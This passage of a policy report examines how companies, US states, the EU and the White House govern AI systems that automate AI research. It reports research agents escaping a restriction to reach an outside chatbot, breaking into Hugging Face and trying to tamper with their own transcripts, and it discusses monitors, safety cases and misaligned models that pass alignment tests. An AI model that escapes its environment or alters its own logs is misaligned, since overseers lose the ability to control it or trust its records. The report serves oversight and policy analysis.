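Nobody can measure the pace of research precisely enough to settle such a close case. METR's 95% confidence interval for the benchmark speed-up ran from 1.5 to 2.8 times, so a company could argue either that the pace had doubled or that it hadn't. The rule should therefore specify what happens when the evidence is ambiguous. Anthropic's rule partly does this by counting an expected doubling as well as an observed one. This is sensible because the research behind an acceleration has already happened by the time it shows up in benchmarks.

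### OpenAI's training pause

In 2026, an incident led to a stop more readily than a threshold did. OpenAI paused training in the autumn after the agent reached the outside chatbot. The pause also covered testing and other work in which the company's most capable models used tools, and it lasted until OpenAI had cut off the models' internet access. Training had resumed by November.

The pause shows that a leading developer can stop valuable work at short notice. It didn't test OpenAI's self-improvement threshold, because the company stopped work after a model escaped a restriction, not after it reached a certain level of ability. The incident also gave OpenAI a clear event to respond to and a specific fault to fix. Staff can check whether a model has internet access far more easily than whether AI has doubled the pace of research or whether a model is safe enough to train its successor.

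OpenAI still chose the condition for resuming training and decided when it had met that condition. Cutting off internet access closes the route the agent used, but doesn't change whatever led the agent to look for a way out. Before training resumes, reviewers would ideally also test whether the model tries other routes, such as going through an internal service that has access the model lacks.

Anthropic responded differently when it declared its own threshold met, saying it was evaluating the implications and would publish further reports. UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold* reports that the company was already considering changes to its policy to preserve human control over development. Its rules didn't require a pause, so continuing didn't breach them.

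### Safety cases before training continues

OpenAI has proposed requiring safety cases before frontier training runs continue. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For a training run, that use includes everything the unfinished model can do while it learns, such as running code and using tools.

The case for the research agent's successor might rest on three claims, each needing its own evidence: the model can't reach anything outside its environment, monitors would notice if it tried, and staff would stop the run before it did serious harm. The September incident would have disproved the claim about isolation, supported the claim about monitoring, and cast doubt on the claim about staff, because they took more than two and a half hours to stop the run. A reviewer could then say what had to improve before training continued.

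A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer. When the evidence is ambiguous, work waits until the developer shows that the system is safe enough, whereas under a threshold work usually continues until someone shows that the system has crossed it. The developer also has to renew the case as the model learns. An argument that relies on the model being too weak to find security flaws no longer holds once the model can find them, so the case should name the test result at which training will pause for another review.

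In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. The report relied heavily on a staff survey with a small sample and loosely framed questions. Its conclusion may still have been right, but a safety case should give people better grounds for accepting a conclusion than the developer's confidence in it.

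Alignment tests may not reveal whether a model is misaligned. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard tests failed to distinguish production models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned, including one called Hacker-Opus. Evidence about the environment a model runs in is easier to trust. An outside team can try to break out of it and can measure how long staff take to shut down a run. For now, safety cases should depend as much as possible on limits that would still hold if the model were misaligned. Such limits will become harder to set up as models get better at finding security flaws, and a company that can no longer make the safety case would have to stop.

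### Who may change the rules

The companies wrote these rules and can rewrite them. In Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin objects that the third version of Anthropic's policy dropped unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if the company couldn't provide enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei answered Calvin's wider criticism by listing costly decisions, including delaying Mythos, filtering biological content aggressively and refusing to sell to companies based in China. These decisions are evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up revenue for safety, but they don't replace a commitment, because outsiders can't predict which costs it will accept next time.

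The companies have serious reasons to want flexibility. A careful developer that stops alone may lose its lead to a less careful one, along with its influence over how the industry behaves. OpenAI's 2025 framework also lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Early thresholds were also rough guesses about systems that didn't exist, and binding a company to a badly chosen measure could stop harmless work while missing dangerous work. Anthropic's present policy, for example, distinguishes doubling researchers' productivity from doubling progress, an important distinction when staff report 12-fold gains.

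But every developer can make the argument about competitors. If each may continue because the others are continuing, no threshold will stop any of them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus as saying that it will slow down only together with the industry, and that its business depends on using AI to build better AI. Anthropic would also still have large bills to pay if it paused training. Observer reports that it has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. It owes $70.7 billion of that in the year to September 2027, more than twice its revenue for the first nine months of 2026.

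Changing how a company measures a threshold is easier to justify than changing what happens when the company reaches it. Better measurement should be welcome, even if it shows that an earlier trigger was too sensitive, but weakening the consequence as the company nears the threshold defeats the threshold's purpose. One remedy is to let changes to the consequences take effect only after a delay and after outside reviewers have published their view. Companies could still correct bad rules, but they couldn't avoid a stop by rewriting the rule just before it applies.

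Keeping a goal's original wording public also helps. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves goals that the company has completed or substantially changed. One was to build an internal method of finding ways round its chemical and biological safeguards. The method had to do at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. Anthropic declared the goal complete in October 2026, nearly three months early. Readers can compare that claim with the original target, though Anthropic made the assessment itself.

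A company could also commit to having humans make certain decisions, however capable its agents become. Anthropic is considering requiring human approval for "certain decisions", but hasn't said which. Good candidates would be approving a successor's training, relaxing the monitoring of agents and restarting a run after an incident. Unlike the pace of research, these decisions can be dated and signed, so an outside evaluator could check whether a person made each one and what evidence they had.

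## What laws and governments require

None of the main American or European laws on advanced AI requires a person to approve the training of a successor model. They mostly require developers to write down how they manage severe risks, follow what they wrote, and report serious incidents. Some of these duties cover AI that a company uses only internally, which matters because companies use research agents internally and would probably run a successor internally first.

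### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). It covers "frontier" models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Most of its duties apply to "large" developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

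The text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in one of several listed ways, such as a model evading the control of its developer or user. The framework must also cover internal use of models, including the risk that a model evades oversight.

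SB 53 gives a company's own policy some legal force. If a company promised in its framework that people would approve every large training run, letting an AI agent approve one would break the law. But SB 53 doesn't require companies to make that promise, and a company can withdraw it later if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

Outsiders learn less about internal models than about released ones. A developer must publish a report on a new or substantially modified frontier model only when it makes the model available to others. The developer describes in its own framework what counts as a substantial modification. For models it uses internally, it sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. A laboratory that finished a new model every three weeks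 could complete four between quarterly summaries.

The summaries are confidential. According to a California State Assembly analysis, lawmakers removed assessments of internal models from the public disclosure requirements during negotiations. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is tiny for companies of this size. Anthropic's commitments for the year to September 2027 average $1 million about every seven minutes. Lawmakers also dropped contractors from the whistleblower protections, which could matter if a company hires contractors to read its agents' transcripts.

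*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) defends the law as a way to gather evidence before governments commit to stricter rules, and the law can serve that purpose. The paper also lists recursive self-improvement among the challenges that California still has to address.

### When a developer must report an incident

SB 53 gives developers 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most types of incident count only if they cause harm. For example, loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The exception is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, which counts even without harm if it happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

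It is unclear whether the Hugging Face break-in meets this definition. Nobody is known to have died or been hurt, so it would probably have to count as deception. Chan and colleagues report that the agents tried to tamper with their own transcripts, which looks like an attempt to subvert monitoring. The test was designed to measure hacking, not deception, so the exemption for tests probably wouldn't apply. A company could still argue that the episode didn't show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders can't look up how a company applied the definition. The state will publish anonymised summaries each year, starting in January 2027.

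OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in on 20 July. If the incident qualified, California's reporting deadline would have been 4 August. Under the 72-hour rule that New York and Illinois have chosen, it would have been 23 July. Neither deadline would have shortened the eight weeks between the first sighting of the message board and the discovery, because a reporting duty has no effect until somebody at the company recognises the problem.

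### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act follows California's law closely. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment adopted a revenue test for large developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes a definition of deceptive incidents that matches California's almost word for word. Each incident report must state whether the incident involved internal use, according to the insurance publisher IRMI.

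One difference is that the amendment's text, published by the New York State Senate, has a section on rulemaking authority. The state could fill a gap without another statute by using that authority to specify what developers must report about automated research.

Illinois went further with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which passed the House by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) reports that the bill requires the same quarterly summaries on internal use as California. It also requires an annual independent audit.

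| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| **In force** | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| **Deadline for reporting a critical incident** | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| **If death or serious injury is imminent** | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| **Independent audit** | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

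According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the audits required by the Illinois law start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the Act and assesses its internal compliance controls. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* adds that the law sets criteria for the auditor's independence.

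An audit of this kind can catch a company that ignores its own framework, but it is less useful when the framework itself is weak. For example, if the framework lets an AI reviewer clear every change to a successor's training that it doesn't flag, the auditor could confirm that the reviewer cleared the changes and find the company fully compliant. The first audits will also come late if AI has automated most AI research by then.

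### How better algorithms could take a model out of the law

All these laws need a way to decide which models they cover. California's limit of 10²⁶ operations is based on the computation used to train a model, not what the model can do. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year. At that rate, a model that takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train today could be matched in a year by an equally capable one that takes about 0.7 × 10²⁶, which would fall below the limit.

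SB 53 closes part of this gap by counting the compute used for later fine-tuning towards a model's total. This covers a developer that keeps training the same model, but not a research agent that finds a way to train a new one from the start with less compute. The company would remain a frontier developer because of its other models, but the law would only encourage it to report incidents involving the new model, not require it to. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to these definitions every year, beginning by 1 January 2027. It will probably need to consider measures of capability as well as training compute.

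### The EU's duties on general-purpose models

The European Union's duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and are separate from its postponed rules for high-risk systems. The AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

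A voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 sets out one way to comply. Signatories must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Code describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Its list of possible sources includes self-improvement and the autonomous creation of AI models, so it addresses the research agent more directly than the state laws do. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights elsewhere, within five days.

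Signatories also agree to continue developing a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. On paper, this commitment is stronger than anything in the state laws because it applies before release. But each developer writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, so the commitment has some of the same weaknesses as the companies' own thresholds.

European rules also cover when a modified model becomes a new one. Under the Commission's guidelines, another company that modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 10²⁵. When the original developer trains the model further after the first large run, it still counts as the same model. A research agent could therefore improve a model many times without creating a legally new one. The Code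 requires an updated report when the model's capabilities change materially, for instance through more training or new tools. Basing the requirement on capabilities makes sense because a small amount of computing power can change behaviour a great deal, but someone at the company has to decide that the change is material.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand access to a model to evaluate it, require the developer to reduce a systemic risk, and restrict or withdraw the model from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These are serious powers over a product on sale, but it is less certain that they cover a research agent that an American company never sells and runs only on its own computers.

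Chan and colleagues conclude that existing reporting rules, including those in California, New York and the EU's Code, either don't adequately cover the internal use of AI for research or don't specify what to measure. An official who received every report these rules require might still not know how much of a successor system's development people had reviewed.

### The White House accord

The American government has so far relied mainly on voluntary measures. An executive order in June 2026 encouraged developers to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access to advanced models before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Earlier drafts had set 90 days. Access before release can reveal that a model is dangerous, but by then the developer may have been using it for months.

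On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord on "super intelligence". National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* describes its four layers:

1. The company runs internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they find.
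3. An outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees both sets of reports.

The accord covers training as well as release, so it applies to more of a company's work than a test of finished products would. The National Law Review stresses that the accord isn't legally binding, carries no penalties and names no agency to supervise it. The accord also doesn't specify who the auditors will be or what they must test. The dangers it lists are cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that access technical systems in unintended ways. It doesn't list AI that trains its own successor, although a control on alignment could cover that.

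On 3 December, officials met the signatories (SpaceX attended for xAI) and set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), a Reuters report based on a White House statement, gives these:

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| **31 December 2026** | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
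| **31 January 2027** | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The deadline for hiring auditors falls a month before the deadline for the minimum standards. This could work well if the auditors help make the standards strict and testable, but each company could instead agree with its own auditor on what to check. The White House statement doesn't require the auditors to publish anything or report problems to the government.

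In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the accord as a path to self-regulation but thinks important questions remain unanswered. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive the public, so it could bring a case against a signatory that falsely claimed to have an independent auditor, but probably not against one that openly left the accord.

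### What stronger rules could reveal or stop

Proposals for further rules differ mainly in whether they let outsiders observe automated research or also let them stop it.

| Proposal | What an outsider could see | What an outsider could stop | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Standard reporting** | How much research AI does, how fast it moves and how people oversee it | Nothing directly | Companies fear losing trade secrets |
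| **Embedded auditors** | Tests, records and decisions as they happen | Nothing, unless the law gives them or a regulator that power | Few people are qualified |
| **Emergency orders** | Only what reports and auditors reveal | A particular model or training run | Officials may act too late, or abuse the power |
| **Limits on computing power or capability** | Data centres, chips and test results | Growth beyond the limit | Better algorithms weaken limits on computing power |
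| **Coordinated slowdown** | Whether rivals are keeping to the agreement | A race among those who join | Cheating, and developers who stay outside |

### Reporting on automated research

Chan and colleagues want companies to report standard figures to governments and third-party auditors. One such figure is the split of research spending between staff, computing power for experiments and computing power for running AI researchers. Economists need this figure to estimate the returns to research effort, but outsiders currently have to guess it.

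Pistillo and colleagues focus on who reviews and decides. Under their proposed standard, a company would list the decisions it reserves for people and describe every case in which an agent made one anyway. It would also report how much computing power agents can use for experiments they choose themselves. They want a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to set up a task force to write the standard quickly.

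Such figures could help rivals as well as regulators. SB 53 partly addresses this by letting companies make redactions to protect trade secrets and security, but they must explain the redactions and keep the full version for five years. Confidential reports let officials see the sensitive parts and compare companies, though the public would have to rely on the officials' judgement.

Reporting takes little effort, and every stronger measure depends on it, but it can't do much by itself. A company could report accurately that its agents now choose most experiments, and no existing American law would give the official who read the report a reason to intervene.

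### Auditors inside the company

An auditor working inside an AI company could check the company's figures directly. Chan and colleagues suggest that independent bodies could evaluate AI systems before internal use, or work inside the company to audit or supervise its research. They compare embedded auditors with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors at power plants and with the federal office that supervises national banks.

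An auditor based at the company could ask why the person who used to approve training changes has moved to another job, which a quarterly summary might never mention. The auditor could also run the planted-flaw tests that Pistillo and colleagues propose. They cite as a precedent American clinical laboratories, which must process samples whose correct results others already know alongside their patients' samples, or face sanctions.

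These companies could easily pay for auditors. Twenty auditors at $500,000 each would cost $10 million a year, or about 0.01% of Anthropic's commitments for the year. Delay would cost far more if training had to wait for their approval. Finding suitable people is also harder than paying them, because the AI companies want to hire them too. One contributor to *Trust but Verify* has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI.

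The auditors couldn't read everything either. OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, a famous problem in mathematics, used around 10,000 agents for 88 hours and generated 130 billion tokens. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that one person would need 3,500 to 4,500 years to read them. Auditors would have to rely on sampling, planted flaws and other AI systems, and would face the same problem of shared mistakes as the companies. But the company couldn't move them to other work when they slowed it down, as it could with its own reviewers.

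### Powers to stop a run

Several bills in Congress would let officials intervene. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the FRONTIER Act would require safety frameworks from developers and give the Secretary of Commerce emergency authority. The AI Kill Switch Act would give such authority to the Secretary of Homeland Security, and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would have the Department of Energy recommend ways to contain dangerous systems. These were still proposals when Pistillo and colleagues wrote in November 2026, so Congress had left oversight to the states and the voluntary accord.

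An emergency order would probably be too slow for an incident like the one in September, when OpenAI's own staff took about two and a half hours to stop a run they were already reviewing. It would be more useful in a dispute that lasts for days, such as one with a company that wants to keep training a model after its auditors have warned that they can't assess it.

Chan and colleagues also suggest setting conditions on further development, such as adequate monitoring of automated research or a limit on how much capabilities may rise in a given period. Such a limit would address the weakness of a fixed review schedule, under which each new model may differ more from the last. But it needs a reliable measure of capability, and these measures can be uncertain, as METR found when it had difficulty deciding whether Anthropic's progress had doubled.

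Computing power is easier to measure. If a modern AI chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, then 100,000 of them need

10²⁶ / (100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds,

or about 29 days, to reach California's limit. A cluster that size draws well over 100 megawatts, so it is hard to hide from an electricity company. But a fixed cap loosens as software improves. If efficiency triples each year, the same 10²⁶ operations will do the work of 9 × 10²⁶ after two years. Automated research could make that happen faster, and a cap on training alone would leave the company's other chips free to run research agents.

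Any power to stop research can also be misused. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed rule could let a government slow every company except one it favours. Delay can also do harm, because AI might make medical treatments available sooner. Narrow powers, with published reasons and a quick appeal to a court, would reduce the risk of favouritism, though a court might struggle to judge the evidence quickly enough to keep up with the research.

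### A coordinated slowdown and how to verify it

The main objection to binding commitments is that rivals will continue developing AI. A coordinated slowdown is meant to remove that objection by having rivals slow down together. Each would then need evidence that the others were complying.

How quickly inspectors detect cheating matters as much as whether they detect it. If one developer secretly works at *s* times the agreed pace for *t* months, it gains

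(*s* − 1) × *t*

months of extra progress. At twice the pace, a month of cheating gains one month. At ten times the pace, which Chan and colleagues think possible after full automation, it gains nine. An inspection every six months might be enough for the first cheat but would be almost useless against the second.

How hard an agreement is to verify depends partly on what it forbids. Inspectors can count chips and measure a data centre's power use without learning much about the research done there. But they can't tell from the outside whether the chips are being used to answer customers' questions or to run agents that design a successor system. To verify a limit on automated research, inspectors therefore need access to the work itself, or trusted equipment that reports what kind of work the chips are doing.

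In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe ways to check compliance using security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. They expect that states could eventually combine these so that if one check fails, another can still work, but much of the technology still has to be built or tested against people trying to defeat it. It would also need safeguards against governments using it for other purposes.

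Countries could start with three easier steps that Chan and colleagues suggest: sharing information about incidents, agreeing on which early signs of an intelligence explosion to report, and funding research into verification. The researchers also warn that a state which expects a rival to gain a decisive military lead might threaten or take pre-emptive action. Sharing information about incidents wouldn't remove that danger, but it would give governments some practice in judging each other's reports before much depended on them.

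All six companies that signed the accord are American, so it can't solve the problem of rivals abroad. European law covers foreign developers that sell in the EU, including Chinese ones, but doesn't require them to slow down together. Monitoring devices and the agreements to use them would take years to prepare, so governments would have to start paying for them before they know whether a slowdown will be necessary.
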